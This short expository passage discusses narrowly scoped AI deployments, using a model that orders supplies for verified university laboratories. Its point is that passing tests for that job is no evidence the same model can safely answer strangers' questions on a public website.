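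Some of these differences shrink if a company gives a model a narrow job. A model that orders supplies for verified university laboratories has known customers and suppliers, and a plan could let the model use a new supplier after the model passes set tests. But the same underlying model may also answer strangers' questions on a public website, and passing the tests for ordering supplies is no evidence that it can answer those questions safely.
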